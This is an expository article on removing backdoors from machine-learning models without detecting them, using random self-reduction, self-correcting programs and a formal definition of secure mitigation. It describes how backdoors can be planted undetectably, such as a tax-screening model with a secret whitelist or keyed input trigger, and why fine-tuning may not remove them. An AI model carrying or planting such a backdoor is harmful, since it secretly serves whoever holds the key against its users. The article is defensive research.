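# Removing Backdoors from Machine Learning Models Without Detecting Them: Random Self-Reduction and Fourier Learning

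## Backdoors, and the idea of removing one without finding it

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden behavior that lets whoever planted it choose the model's answer on certain inputs, while the model works normally on the rest. The risk comes mostly from models that people did not train themselves. Many organizations lack the data, computing power and expertise to train a model, so they download one from a public repository or buy one from a specialist company, and have to judge it in the form they receive it.

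Most defenses look for the backdoor. A smaller group skips the search and applies a correction procedure to the model's answers, whether or not they are wrong. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) formally defines this kind of defense and proves that it works for several kinds of task. Its methods build on an older theory of programs that correct their own errors, and they require the task to have a certain mathematical structure.

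### Models, loss and two kinds of access

In this theory, a model is a function f that takes an input x and returns a label y, whether a neural network or a lookup table computes it. The ground truth is the real relation between inputs and labels. The population distribution D describes how common each input is and how likely each true label is for that input. True labels can be noisy. For example, if two tax returns look identical but only one is fraudulent, no function can label both correctly.

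Loss is a model's average error on D. For yes-or-no labels the usual measure is the 0-1 loss, the probability that the model gets a random input wrong:

L(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) a random pair from D.

When labels are numbers, square loss is the average of (f(x) − y)², and cutoff loss is the share of inputs on which the model misses by more than some tolerance δ. Square loss is much more sensitive to a rare, huge error. Suppose a model that estimates tax owed is off by $100 on 99 returns and by $1,000,000 on the hundredth. With δ = $500, its cutoff loss is only 0.01, but its square loss is about 10 billion, nearly all of it from the one return. An attacker who wants a single huge error can therefore hide it far more easily from a defender who measures cutoff loss.

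A defender can learn from labeled samples and from queries. A labeled sample is a pair (x, y) drawn at random from D. Its label is correct up to noise, but the defender can't choose x, and the label may cost money to obtain, for instance if it requires a full audit. In a query, the defender chooses any x and immediately gets f(x) from the suspect model f, which the untrusted party supplied, but the attacker may have decided what f(x) is. Query access, or black-box access, is the ability to make such queries without seeing the model's code or parameters.

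### A tax model with a secret whitelist

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which the IRS, the US tax authority, wants a model to do the first screening of tax filings. A human auditor examines every filing the model flags, and the IRS approves the rest without further review. The IRS lacks the expertise to build the model, so it buys one from a company named Eve. The model is 90% accurate on filings from random taxpayers, so its loss is 0.1.

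Eve cannot easily lie about that number. If the model's true loss is 10% and the IRS tests it on 10,000 filings it has already audited, the measured error rate has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 10,000) = 0.003, so it will nearly always fall between 9% and 11%.

But suppose Eve has built in a secret whitelist of favored people whose filings always pass. Say that 100 million people file and that 1,000 of them are on the list. Even if all 1,000 cheat, the loss rises by at most 0.00001, from 10% to 10.001%. A random test set of 10,000 filings contains, on average, a tenth of a whitelisted person. And if one does turn up, the IRS sees one more missed fraud among about a thousand ordinary mistakes. (Eve could equally keep a blacklist, and have people it dislikes audited year after year.)

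In the other, worse version of the example, Eve engineers the model so that it will pass any filing after some small secret change. The change might be in how the address is written, such as "133 E 64th St." in place of "133 East 64th Street", and working out the right variant for a given filing requires a key that only Eve has. Eve can then charge tax evaders to reformat their returns. Filings almost never have the right format by chance, so a test on random filings is very unlikely to include one that does.

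In both versions, loss is an average over D, but a customer of Eve's cares about one input. Neekon Vafa, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, said in a 2026 lecture at MIT, *Backdoors in ML*, that accuracy "does not say anything about worst-case performance".

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a backdoor as an adversarial choice of one function among the many whose loss is at most some fixed level, ε₀. This general definition does not involve triggers or keys. Suppose inputs are 20 bits long and all equally likely, with yes-or-no labels and no noise. There are 1,048,576 inputs, so a model with a loss of at most 1% may be wrong on any 10,485 of them, and the attacker has more than 2^84,000 such functions to choose from. An honest training run also produces one of these functions, but no adversary chooses which one. The definition is deliberately broad because a defense that works against every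 choice of function does not require predicting what attackers will try next.

### What a search can and cannot find

Searching for backdoors has had mixed results. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started a program on it called TrojAI in 2020. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), found that looking for statistical oddities in a model's weights works best on small models and much less well on large ones. Working backward to the input that triggers the backdoor did better but required a lot of computation. The report also found that models develop exploitable weaknesses without sabotage, by learning false shortcuts from their training data, which makes it harder to distinguish a flawed model from a sabotaged one. It describes removing a known backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance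 as an unsolved problem.

Some backdoors provably cannot be detected efficiently. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines two levels of undetectability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm with query access can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. It is white-box undetectable if this holds even when the algorithm sees everything, including the weights and the training data. Each proof assumes that a certain computational problem, of the kind that encryption and digital signatures depend on, has no efficient solution.

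The black-box result applies to every classifier, meaning any model that sorts inputs into categories. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. An IRS official would not find one even after years of trying address formats. Someone who inspected the model's internals might notice something odd but, as Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains, could not reverse-engineer the mechanism.

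The white-box results are stronger but much narrower, covering only two simple types of network with a single layer of artificial neurons between input and output. In the first, the random Fourier feature network, that layer keeps its initial random weights and training adjusts only the final layer. The second is similar but uses random ReLUs, units that leave positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero. In both cases the attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) built the first type with ordinary Python numerical libraries and could not distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one with any of six statistical tests. It did not establish that the underlying problem is hard at the small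 sizes tried.

Networks in current use have many layers and usually adjust all of them in training, and the 2022 white-box proofs do not reach that far. Work from 2026 goes part of the way. In July Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a result for feedforward networks of any depth, under three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input from n numbers to m.
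- The remaining layers together are bi-Lipschitz, meaning that a small change going in cannot become a very large change coming out, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, as pixel values are.

Here the honest and backdoored models are close in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance is roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so it shrinks as the first layer compresses more. It limits how well any detector can tell the two models apart, even with unlimited computing time, and this part of the result needs no cryptographic assumption.

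The attacker gets something different, however. Eve's key in the tax example lets her change the model's answer by slightly changing the input. The key of Bogdanov and colleagues lets the attacker take any input and produce a different, possibly distant one on which the model gives almost the same output. They use cryptography to show that nobody else can efficiently produce pairs whose outputs match so closely. The 2022 paper doesn't compare the attacker with everyone else in this way, and Bogdanov and colleagues report that an outsider can do better than the key holder on its random Fourier feature backdoor.

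Two papers from May study backdoors in the kinds of image classifiers that people download. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, proved white-box undetectability for pre-trained convolutional networks and Vision Transformers, the two main designs for images, again under a cryptographic assumption. Their attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, point out that the clean model in the proof's comparison is the original with random noise added to its weights, and that ordinary training does not produce such models. The theorem therefore does not cover a defender who asks why the weights contain noise at all. Eggen and colleagues plant a backdoor in the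 same two families of network without relying on added noise, but they only conjecture that nobody can detect it.

All these attackers control the weights or the random numbers used in training. An attacker who can only slip mislabeled examples into the training data is weaker. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if such an attacker can install a rule for which inputs set off the backdoor, a defender can learn the same rule by rerunning the attacker's training procedure. The defender needs that procedure and as many labeled examples of triggering and harmless inputs as the attacker used. This does not help the IRS much, because Eve controlled every step of training and the IRS has no examples of doctored filings to learn from.

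### Removing what nobody can find

An undetectable backdoor is not necessarily permanent, according to Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 paper. He told Quanta Magazine that scrubbing a network without detecting anything "is analogous to using some hand sanitizer". Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues credit him with the comparison and explain it in terms of handwashing. People can't see the germs on their hands, but they wash anyway, because washing removes any germs that are there and does no harm if there are none.

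The comparison holds up because detection and removal are different tasks. Detecting a backdoor requires an algorithm to give different answers for the backdoored model and the clean one, which no efficient algorithm can do if the backdoor is undetectable. An algorithm that removes the backdoor has to produce the same result from both models, and no theorem about undetectability rules that out. A trivial way to remove any backdoor without detecting it is to throw the suspect model away and train a new one on labeled samples, but this wastes the work the IRS paid Eve for. A useful defense therefore has to use the suspect model enough to make the job much less work than retraining, without carrying over the attacker's choices.

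Training a suspect model a little further on clean data is an obvious way to scrub it, but this does not always remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that their black-box backdoors can survive such training, and Choudhary and colleagues found that it weakened their attack in some configurations but not reliably in others.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call an algorithm a mitigator if it turns a suspect model into safe predictions without deciding whether the model has a backdoor. Predictions are safe, roughly, if they are nearly the same as those of a clean model that depends only on the ground truth. A global mitigator outputs a whole clean model. The IRS would run it once, then screen every filing with the new model instead of Eve's. A local mitigator takes one input and outputs a corrected label for that input alone. The IRS would run it on each filing, with new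 queries to Eve's model every time, which can take far less work than building a complete replacement.

Both kinds require two conditions. First, the suspect model must have low loss. The IRS can check this itself, using a number of labeled samples that grows as 1/ε₀², so on the order of 100 for a loss of 0.1 and 10,000 for a loss of 0.01. Second, under the population distribution, the true labels must lie close to a function of some known, well-structured kind, such as a linear function or a low-degree polynomial. This second condition is the only security assumption, and in general the defender has to rely on prior knowledge of the task to accept it. It concerns taxpayers and fraud, which Eve does not control. The defender assumes nothing about the suspect model beyond its measured accuracy, so Eve may have built it in any way.

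If the true relation between filings and fraud has no such structure, the guarantee does not hold. The IRS must also collect the labeled filings itself, because testing Eve's model against answers she supplied would establish nothing.

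## How a faulty program can be made to correct itself

A local mitigator has to use a model to get a safe label for one input, even though the model may be wrong on that input. It can do this if the task lets it compute the label from the model's answers on other, random inputs. Computer scientists call this a random self-reduction, an idea they developed in the 1980s, first for encryption and then for ordinary software with bugs.

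### From encryption to buggy software

An early example is Goldwasser and Micali's *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* (1982). They wanted to base encryption on a problem that is hard for almost every input, because a problem that is hard only occasionally would leave most messages readable. Their problem uses a number N that is the product of two large secret primes. A number q is a quadratic residue if it is the remainder of some square number after division by N. A quick test rules out half of all candidates, and exactly half of the rest are residues. In 1982 nobody knew an efficient way to tell which ones without knowing the primes.

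Suppose someone has a box that gives the right answer for slightly more than half of these remaining candidates. Goldwasser and Micali proved that its owner could use it to decide whether any candidate is a residue, with near certainty. To test a candidate q, the owner picks a random number z and gives the box q·z² instead of q. This product is a residue exactly when q is. (Modulo 77, for example, 15 is 13², so 15·2² = 60 is 26².) Because z is random, the product is equally likely to be any of the residues if q is one, or any of the remaining non-residues if it isn't.

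Suppose the box answers "residue" for 60% of residues and 45% of non-residues, so it is right 57.5% of the time. The owner can measure the 60% by feeding it random squares, which are always residues. If the owner then feeds it 10,000 disguised copies of q, it will answer "residue" about 6,000 times if q is a residue and about 4,500 times if not, give or take about 50. The owner can therefore tell whether q is a residue without learning which numbers the box gets wrong.

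Goldwasser and Micali used this to argue that if the problem is hard for some q, it must also be hard for random q, so no such box exists. Later researchers took the box to be a real program with bugs. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains why the usual remedies disappointed them. A formal proof that a program is correct is nearly always more complex than the program, and comparing the program with a second one doesn't help if both programmers made the same mistake.

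In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed program checkers. A checker runs alongside a program and, if the answer at the current input is wrong, detects the error with high probability but does not correct it. In 1990 Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld proposed self-correctors, which use a program that is right on most inputs to compute the right answer on any input. According to Goldreich, Rubinfeld and Sudan's *Learning Polynomials with Queries*, Richard Lipton introduced the same idea independently.

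### Correcting a linear function

The simplest self-corrector works for linear functions on a finite group. A finite group is a finite set whose elements can be added and subtracted without leaving the set, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 99 when 99 + 1 wraps around to 0. A function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y.

Take f(x) = 7x modulo 100, and a program P that is supposed to compute it. P is right on 90 of the 100 inputs. An attacker chose the other ten, and 23 is one of them. A user who wants f(23), which is 61, can proceed as follows:

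1. Draw u at random from 0 to 99.
2. Query P at 23 + u and at u.
3. Subtract the second answer from the first.
4. Repeat with a new u each time, and return the most common result.

If u is 58, the queries go to 81 and 58. P returns 67 and 6, and the difference is 61.

Each possible value of 23 + u comes from exactly one u, so the first query is as random as u itself. Ten values of u therefore make the first answer wrong, and ten make the second answer wrong, so at most 20 of the 100 can make the result wrong. In general, if P has error rate ε, a round fails with probability at most 2ε. This is true even though the two queries are closely related, because the chance that at least one answer is wrong is never more than the sum of the two chances. The bound holds for every x and every set of errors the attacker could have chosen.

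Taking a majority vote over repeated rounds makes errors rarer. With ε = 0.1, a single round fails at most 20% of the time, a vote over 15 rounds at most 0.4% of the time, and a vote over 100 rounds less than once in 60 million. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the reliability the user wants. The vote works as long as each round is right more than half the time, which this argument guarantees for any ε below 1/4. The MIT course notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* use ε = 1/8.

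This requires P to be a fixed function. If P could store earlier queries, an attacker could program it to recognize that 81 and 58 differ by 23 and to adjust the second answer accordingly.

Correction saves little over learning f outright when there is only one coefficient to find. But if f takes n variables, each with its own coefficient, learning f requires finding all n coefficients, while a round of correction still takes two queries.

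### Testing, and what replaces it for a model

A self-corrector is only useful if P is right often enough, so Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld paired it with a self-tester to check this without any known answers. The self-tester draws x and y at random and checks whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). Let δ be the fraction of pairs that fail. The MIT notes prove that if δ is below 1/16, then P agrees with some exactly linear function on all but at most a fraction 2δ of inputs.

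The linear function in question is the one that self-correction would produce. For each x, let every y cast a vote for the value P(x + y) − P(y), and let g(x) be the winner. The proof has three steps:

- **g mostly agrees with P.** Picture a grid with a row for each x and a column for each y, and mark every cell where the vote differs from P(x). A share δ of all cells is marked, so at most a share 2δ of the rows can be half marked or more. In every other row, P(x) wins.
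- **g is linear wherever the vote is lopsided.** For any z, P(x + y + z) − P(z) is the sum of P(x + y + z) − P(y + z), which is a vote about x, and P(y + z) − P(z), which is a vote about y. If fewer than a quarter of the votes about x go astray, and fewer than a quarter of those about y, then both votes are for the winner for more than half of all z. So g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y).
- **The vote is lopsided everywhere.** In more than half of the rows, at most a share 2δ of the cells is marked. Any x is therefore the sum of two inputs from such rows, and by the previous step at most 4δ of the votes about x go astray. This is less than a quarter.

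The limit of 1/16 comes from this particular proof. The true limit is 2/9, and a counterexample by Don Coppersmith shows it can't be higher. Let the inputs be the integers modulo a multiple of 3, and let f(x) be 0, 1 or −1 when x leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2 after division by 3. f fails the test only if x and y both leave remainder 1 or both leave remainder 2, so it passes 7 times out of 9. But the only linear function from this group to the ordinary integers is always zero, and f differs from it on two thirds of inputs.

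P can pass the test and still compute the wrong linear function. A program that returns 8x modulo 100 passes every time, even if the task was 7x. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld therefore added a second check that compares neighboring inputs. For the task 7x, P(z + 1) should equal P(z) + 7. Warmbrand gives the full procedure for multiplication modulo a number. If the user accepts a 1% chance of a wrong verdict, the procedure takes about 6,900 rounds of the linearity check and 190 of the neighbor check. It passes programs with an error rate of at most 1/864 and fails those with an error rate of 1/16 or more. Programs in between may pass or fail.

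The neighbor check works because the programmer knows from the definition of multiplication how much the answer should change from one input to the next. Nobody has a definition like that for tax fraud, so Eve could sell the IRS an exactly linear model with the wrong coefficients, and it would pass every linearity check. Trusted labeled samples solve this problem because they let the IRS compare the model with the truth directly.

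The linearity test could still help check the assumption about the ground truth. If a model disagrees with the true labels on a fraction ε₀ of inputs and with a linear function on a fraction 2δ, then the linear function disagrees with the true labels on at most a fraction ε₀ + 2δ, even if an attacker built the model.

### The calculator example and its flaw

In his 2026 lecture, Vafa introduces self-correction by comparing a backdoored model to a calculator that is occasionally wrong. To compute x + y, the user draws a random r, computes (x + r) + (y − r), repeats this many times, and takes the most common result.

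Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give a similar example, in which a program P computes x + u, y − u, and then the sum of those two results, all modulo n. They suppose that P is wrong on 15% of inputs, chosen independently at random. All three calls are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%, so a round fails at most 39% of the time and a majority vote will nearly always be right.

This does not work against an attacker. Let n be 1,000, and suppose the user wants 123 + 456. Of the million pairs of numbers P might have to add, 1,000 sum to 579 modulo 1,000. The attacker makes P return 580 for those pairs and changes nothing else. P is now wrong on only 0.1% of additions, far fewer than 15%. But whatever u is, the last step of every round adds two numbers whose sum should be 579, so every round returns 580, and so does the vote.

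The example is correct as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues state it, because they assume that the errors fall at random. Even then, their bound on the failure rate includes a term that extra rounds do not reduce. That term covers the small chance that the errors are concentrated on the pairs with the sum the user needs, which an attacker can arrange deliberately.

The flaw is that the last query is random only among pairs with one particular sum, while P's error rate is an average over all pairs. The user can fix this by treating (x, y) as a single input and adding independent random numbers, u to x and v to y. With u = 700 and v = 250, the user asks P for 823 + 706, which is 529 modulo 1,000, and for 700 + 250, which is 950. Subtracting gives 529 − 950, which is 579 modulo 1,000. Each query is now equally likely to be any of the million pairs, so the attacker's errors affect at most 0.2%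 of rounds.

The user must do that last subtraction without P. If P did it, the attacker could make every round give a wrong answer by corrupting the 1,000 subtractions whose answer is 579. But someone who can subtract reliably doesn't need a program to add, because 123 + 456 equals 123 − (0 − 456), so the calculator is a poor illustration of why self-correction is useful. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld avoided this circularity by requiring a self-corrector to run faster than any correct program for the task, not counting its calls to P.

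Multiplication modulo R meets this requirement. Warmbrand describes a corrector that randomly splits x into x₁ + x₂ and, independently, y into y₁ + y₂. It queries P for the four products x₁y₁, x₁y₂, x₂y₁ and x₂y₂, then adds them. To find 7·8 modulo 11, for instance, it might split 7 into 10 + 8 (which equals 7 modulo 11) and 8 into 3 + 5. The four products are 8, 6, 2 and 7 modulo 11, and their sum is 23, or 1 modulo 11, which is correct because 56 = 5·11 + 1. Each query is equally likely to be any pair of numbers modulo R. If P is wrong on at most 1/16 of pairs, a round fails at most a quarter of the time, and about 166 rounds reduce the risk of a wrong answer to one in a million. The user only has to do the addition without P, which is much easier than multiplying large numbers.

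Engineers also use this technique against deliberate faults. An attacker with physical access to a chip can disturb it during a computation to cause errors. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* describes a defense that randomizes and repeats individual operations such as modular multiplication, and demonstrates it on RSA digital signatures.

Trusted combining is usually easy for a defender with a suspect model. Predicting fraud is hard, but the IRS can add and subtract a few predictions on its own computers. Getting the distribution right is harder, because each query must follow the distribution on which the defender measured the model's accuracy. The IRS measured the accuracy of Eve's model on real filings. If it added random numbers to every line of a return, it would query the model on filings that no taxpayer would submit, and the model could be wrong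 on all of those and still be 90% accurate on real ones.

### Polynomials over a finite field

Linear functions are a very limited class, but self-correction also works for polynomials over a finite field. A finite field is a finite set whose elements can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided, and the standard example is the whole numbers modulo a prime. The total degree of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term, counting repeats, so x₁x₂ + 3 has degree 2.

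Vafa's lecture gives the basic method. Let f be a polynomial of degree d in n variables, and let x* be the input where the user wants its value. The user draws a line through x* in a random direction and queries P at other points on the line:

1. Draw a direction b, made up of n random elements of the field.
2. Query P at x* + b, x* + 2b, and so on up to x* + (d + 1)b.
3. Find the one polynomial p(t), of degree at most d, that takes these d + 1 values at t = 1, 2, …, d + 1.
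4. Return p(0).

On the line x* + tb, f is a polynomial in t of degree at most d, and its value at t = 0 is f(x*). Since d + 1 values determine such a polynomial, the result is correct whenever all d + 1 answers are correct. Each query is individually equally likely to be any input, because multiplying a random b by a nonzero t and adding x* only rearranges the possible inputs. The field needs at least d + 2 elements to provide d + 1 distinct nonzero values of t. If P is wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs, the chance that any of the d + 1 answers is wrong is at most 1/3, and a majority vote over enough random directions makes the risk as small as the user likes.

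Here is a round of this with f = x₁x₂ + 3 over the whole numbers modulo 7. Let x* be (2, 4), where the true value is 8 + 3 = 11, or 4 modulo 7, and let the random direction be (1, 5). The degree is 2, so the user needs three points:

| t | Point (2 + t, 4 + 5t), modulo 7 | Value of f, modulo 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | 2 |
| 2 | (4, 0) | 3 |
| 3 | (5, 5) | 0 |

For any polynomial p of degree at most 2, p(0) = 3·p(1) − 3·p(2) + p(3). In this example, p(0) = 3·2 − 3·3 + 0 = −3, which is 4 modulo 7. This is the correct value of f(2, 4), and the user has computed it without querying P at (2, 4).

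The method tolerates an error rate of 1/9, which allows five wrong answers among the 49 possible inputs. Suppose an attacker corrupts P at (2, 4), (3, 2) and three other inputs, and that P returns 5 at (3, 2) instead of 2. The direction (1, 5) then gives 3·5 − 3·3 + 0 = 6, which is wrong. But the direction (3, 1) leads to the points (5, 5), (1, 6) and (4, 0), and if P is right at all three, the result is 3·0 − 3·2 + 3 = −3, which is again 4. Each corrupted input other than (2, 4) lies on the user's path for only three of the 49 directions. The direction (0, 0) is also bad, because it sends every query to (2, 4) itself. At most 4·3 + 1 = 13 directions can therefore give a wrong result, and the attacker can't influence which direction the user draws.

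The advantage of correcting P over learning f grows quickly with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree 3 in 100 variables can have 176,851 coefficients, and learning them all takes at least that many labeled samples. Each round of correction takes four queries to P. If P is wrong on at most 1/12 of inputs, about 250 rounds, or 1,000 queries, are enough to compute one value of f with a one-in-a-million chance of error.

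However, the tolerated error rate shrinks as the degree d grows. Goldreich and colleagues describe how later work removed this limitation. The first correctors for polynomials tolerated a rate on the order of 1/d. *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions* (Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues, 1991) raised this to almost 1/4 for any degree, in fields much larger than d, and a later paper raised it to almost 1/2.

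A figure like 1/4 could come from the following argument. The user can query many more than d + 1 points on the line and look for a polynomial of degree d that fits most of the answers. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if somewhat more than half of the answers are right, only the true polynomial fits that many of them. If P's error rate is ε, the average fraction of wrong answers on a line is also ε, so at most a fraction 2ε of lines have half or more of their answers wrong. When ε is a little below 1/4, this is less than half of the lines, so most lines give the right result.

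The method also depends on which inputs are allowed. In a finite field, a line wraps around, which keeps every point on it uniform. Gemmell and colleagues extended the reduction for polynomials to the rational numbers. But on a bounded region of real-valued inputs, evenly spaced points on a random line no longer have the right distribution, so the method fails. If the inputs can only be strings of zeros and ones, a line will usually leave the set of allowed inputs. That case needs other techniques, and *Low Degree Local Correction Over the Boolean Cube* (2024) analyzes one for polynomials of higher degree.

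No self-corrector that has access only to P can handle an error rate above 1/2. If P matches one polynomial on 45% of inputs and a different one on another 45%, there is no way to tell from P's answers which is the true function. The algorithm of Goldreich and colleagues instead returns a list of every polynomial that agrees with P on more than a chosen share of inputs. A defender with a few trusted labels could use them to pick the right one.

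## What it means to have removed a backdoor

A self-corrector succeeds if it returns the true value of a function, such as 7 times 23 modulo 100. A defender with a suspect model has no such clear target, because some true labels are noisy and others are unknown. The IRS, for example, only knows the label of a tax return that somebody has audited. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore say, roughly, that a mitigator has removed the backdoor if its output would have been nearly the same whichever model the attacker had supplied, provided that model was accurate on average.

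### The definition

The mitigator's output has to match a canonical model, which depends on the ground truth and not on the suspect model. Mitigators use random numbers and random labeled samples, so their output varies from run to run, and the definition compares distributions over models. It needs some notation:

- F is the family of population distributions for which the defense is supposed to work.
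- C_D is the canonical distribution over clean models when the population distribution is D.
- G_f is the distribution of the mitigator's output when the suspect model is f.
- λ is a measure of how much two distributions differ. The defender chooses it.
- μ(s) is a failure bound that is negligible in the security parameter s, meaning that it eventually falls faster than 1/s, 1/s² or any other fixed power. An example is 2^−s.

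A mitigator is secure for F if there is a negligible μ such that:

1. for every D in F,
2. there is a canonical distribution C_D such that,
3. for every s and every suspect model f with loss L(f) ≤ ε₀,
4. λ(G_f, C_D) ≤ μ(s), and a model g drawn from G_f has L(g) ≥ ε₁ with probability at most μ(s).

The first half of line 4 is the security condition and the second half is the accuracy condition. In symbols, the whole definition is

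∃μ ∀D ∈ F ∃C_D ∀s ∀f with L(f) ≤ ε₀: λ(G_f, C_D) ≤ μ(s) and Pr[L(g) ≥ ε₁] ≤ μ(s).

The self-corrector for linear functions modulo 100 fits this pattern. If the true function is 7x, the canonical model is also 7x. The majority vote almost always gives the canonical answer, no matter which ten inputs the attacker corrupts. The number of rounds is set by s.

That corrector is a local mitigator. It draws new random numbers for every input, so its answers are slightly random and can differ when the same input is repeated. A global mitigator uses its random numbers once, to produce one fixed model.

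### Why the canonical model has to come first

The definition puts "there is a canonical distribution" before "for every suspect model", so the same distribution must work for all suspect models. If the order were reversed, each suspect model could have its own canonical distribution. A mitigator that returned Eve's model unchanged would satisfy that definition, because one could declare Eve's model canonical.

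With the quantifiers in this order, the same C_D must work for every f that Eve might deliver. Suppose λ is total variation distance. Then for any two suspect models with low enough loss, the mitigator's output distributions are each within μ(s) of C_D, and so within 2μ(s) of each other. Now suppose Eve tries to send one bit through the mitigator by delivering one such model for "yes" and another for "no". An accomplice with unlimited computing power who examines the cleaned model guesses the bit correctly with probability at most ½ + μ(s). In the earlier example with 20-bit inputs, Eve had more than 2^84,000 functions to choose from, but the accomplice can learn almost nothing about her choice from the cleaned model.

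The order also fixes f before the mitigator draws its random numbers and samples, so the guarantee doesn't cover cases where Eve sees the IRS's audited returns first and builds her model around them.

Undetectability sounds similar but is a much weaker condition. The definition that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues use compares the distribution of backdoored models with that of honestly trained ones, averaged over the maker's random choices, and the detector never sees the key.

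A model with low average error can still have a backdoor. Suppose there are a million possible returns, and honest training gives a model that is wrong on exactly one of them, chosen at random. Eve picks a return at random, builds the model that is wrong there, and remembers which return it was. Her models have exactly the same distribution as honest ones, with a total variation distance of zero, so no detector can do better than guessing, yet Eve knows where the error is.

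Now let C_D be the uniform distribution over these million models. Returning Eve's model untouched no longer works, because the output is then always that one model, which is at a distance of 0.999999 from C_D. No other C_D helps, since it would have to put nearly all its weight on each of the million models at once. A secure mitigator must produce nearly the same output distribution whichever of these models Eve supplies, so the probability that its output is wrong at the return she picked is at most one in a million plus μ(s).

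This is also why total variation distance can appear in both an attack and a defense. The closeness that Bogdanov and colleagues proved for their backdoored networks is likewise averaged over the maker's random choices. For any fixed key, a network built around that key always responds to it, while an honest network almost never would.

### How close is close enough

The protection the definition gives depends on λ. The strictest measure that Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use is total variation distance, and they achieve security under it for global mitigation. It covers every property of the output model, including how the model treats combinations of inputs. If a canonical model flags a given return with probability 97% and μ(s) is one in a million, the mitigator's model flags it with probability between 96.9999% and 97.0001%, whatever Eve did.

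For labels that are numbers, they also define a weaker grade called cutoff loss security, which their local mitigators achieve. Here the canonical model is a single function c, and the mitigator's answer y* has to satisfy

Pr[|y* − c(x*)| ≥ δ₁] ≤ μ(s) for every input x*.

The suspect model must be within a smaller tolerance δ₀ of the true label on all but a fraction ε of inputs. Suppose Eve's model estimates tax owed, the canonical estimate for one taxpayer is $21,000, and δ₁ is $500. Eve can't change the estimate to $5, but this grade of security doesn't prevent her from choosing any value between $20,501 and $21,499. With the simplest mitigator for linear functions, an attacker actually has this control.

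The bound applies to each input separately, so the chance of at least one bad estimate can grow with the number of inputs. If the IRS processes 100 million returns and wants at most a one-in-a-million chance that any estimate is off by $500 or more, it needs μ(s) to be at most 10^−14. This is practical because μ(s) falls quickly as s grows.

An optional third guarantee, mean security, limits what Eve can do inside the error bar. It requires the mitigator to be unbiased, so that the average of y* over the mitigator's randomness is exactly c(x*). Eve could then no longer sell a reliable discount of $499. She could still influence how much the estimates vary, which matters if the IRS acts on a threshold. Suppose the IRS audits anyone whose estimated tax exceeds their reported tax by more than $300, and the taxpayer above reported $20,800. The canonical estimate of $21,000 is only $200 higher,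 so there is no audit. If Eve can make the estimate $20,600 or $21,400 with equal probability, the average is still $21,000, but the taxpayer faces an audit half the time.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that rounding can turn cutoff security into a weak form of total variation security. The defender picks a number β, sets the rounding step to βδ₁, adds a random offset between 0 and βδ₁ to the mitigator's answer, and rounds down to a multiple of the step. The new canonical model does the same to c(x*).

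With β = 10 and δ₁ = $500, the step is $5,000. The canonical estimate of $21,000 becomes $20,000 if the offset is below $4,000 and $25,000 otherwise, so the probabilities are 80% and 20%. If Eve has pushed the estimate up to $21,400, the probabilities become 72% and 28%. The two distributions differ by 0.08.

In general, when the same offset is added to both numbers, they round to different multiples only if the offset falls in a stretch no longer than δ₁, out of a full step of βδ₁. The chance of that is at most 1/β, so the distance from the canonical answer at any single input is at most μ(s) + 1/β, but the error bound grows from δ₁ to (1 + β)δ₁. For β = 10, the distance is at most about 0.1 and the error bound is 11 times larger, or $5,500 in the example.

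This trade-off is poor for many purposes. Raising s doesn't reduce the 1/β term, and reducing that term to one in a thousand would mean accepting errors of up to $500,500. Rounding doesn't reduce Eve's average influence either. She changes the result in only 8% of cases, but by $5,000 each time, so the average is still $400. The lemma is most useful to a defender who minds a reliable small manipulation more than an occasional large one.

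### Why anyone should trust the result

A cleaned model is still derived from Eve's, so a skeptic might refuse to use it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues argue that the user has no reason to object to the mitigator's output if the user would be content with a model drawn from the canonical distribution and doesn't care about differences that λ doesn't capture.

The defender, not Eve, is responsible for both choices. The canonical distribution could be the output distribution of an honest training algorithm, or the uniform distribution over all models with low loss. In the Fourier construction, it is the distribution of what the same mitigator would output if given a well-structured function close to the truth instead of Eve's model. The guarantee only requires this distribution to exist, so nobody has to be able to write it down. The premise about λ is easier to doubt. Total variation distance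 ignores no difference between distributions, but in the audit example a user with a $300 threshold has good reason to care about differences that a $500 cutoff ignores.

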